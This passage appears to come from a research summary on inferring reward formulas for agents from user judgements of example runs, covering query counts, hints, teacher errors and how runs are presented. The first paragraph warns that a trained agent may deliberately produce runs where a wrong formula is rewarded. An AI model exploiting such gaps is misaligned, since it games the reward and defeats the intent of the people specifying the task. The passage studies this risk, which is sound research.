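When the program stopped early, comparing its guess with only three rivals at a time, it found the right formula in only 40 to 64 of 80 trials in the environments, depending on how it ordered the rivals. Random testing rarely exposed the mistakes. Of 135 wrong formulas, 60 random runs exposed three and 300 exposed 21. The undetected ones disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs. But a trained agent doesn't act at random, and it may produce exactly those runs if they make the reward easier to earn.

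Users can also give hints, such as "something required is missing". Correct hints reduced the number of judgements by up to 16%. But when the program used wrong hints to exclude formulas, its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%. Using hints only to decide which competing formulas to compare first was safe even when the hints were wrong.

A simulated teacher that never made mistakes gave all the judgements in these experiments. If a person misjudges 2% of runs, the chance of getting 16 right in a row is about 72%, and a single wrong answer can permanently eliminate the correct formula. Roy and Huang leave human studies and unreliable answers to future work. Their approach does resemble Siu and colleagues' recommendation to show people example runs and have them choose between specifications instead of approving one.

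The user's feedback also depends on how the program presents a run. If it shows only a list of propositions, such as "parcel, then charger", the user can't object to a broken vase. If it shows a video, the user may accept one run and reject another with the same list. No formula over those propositions can agree with both judgements, so the designer would learn that the vocabulary is missing something.
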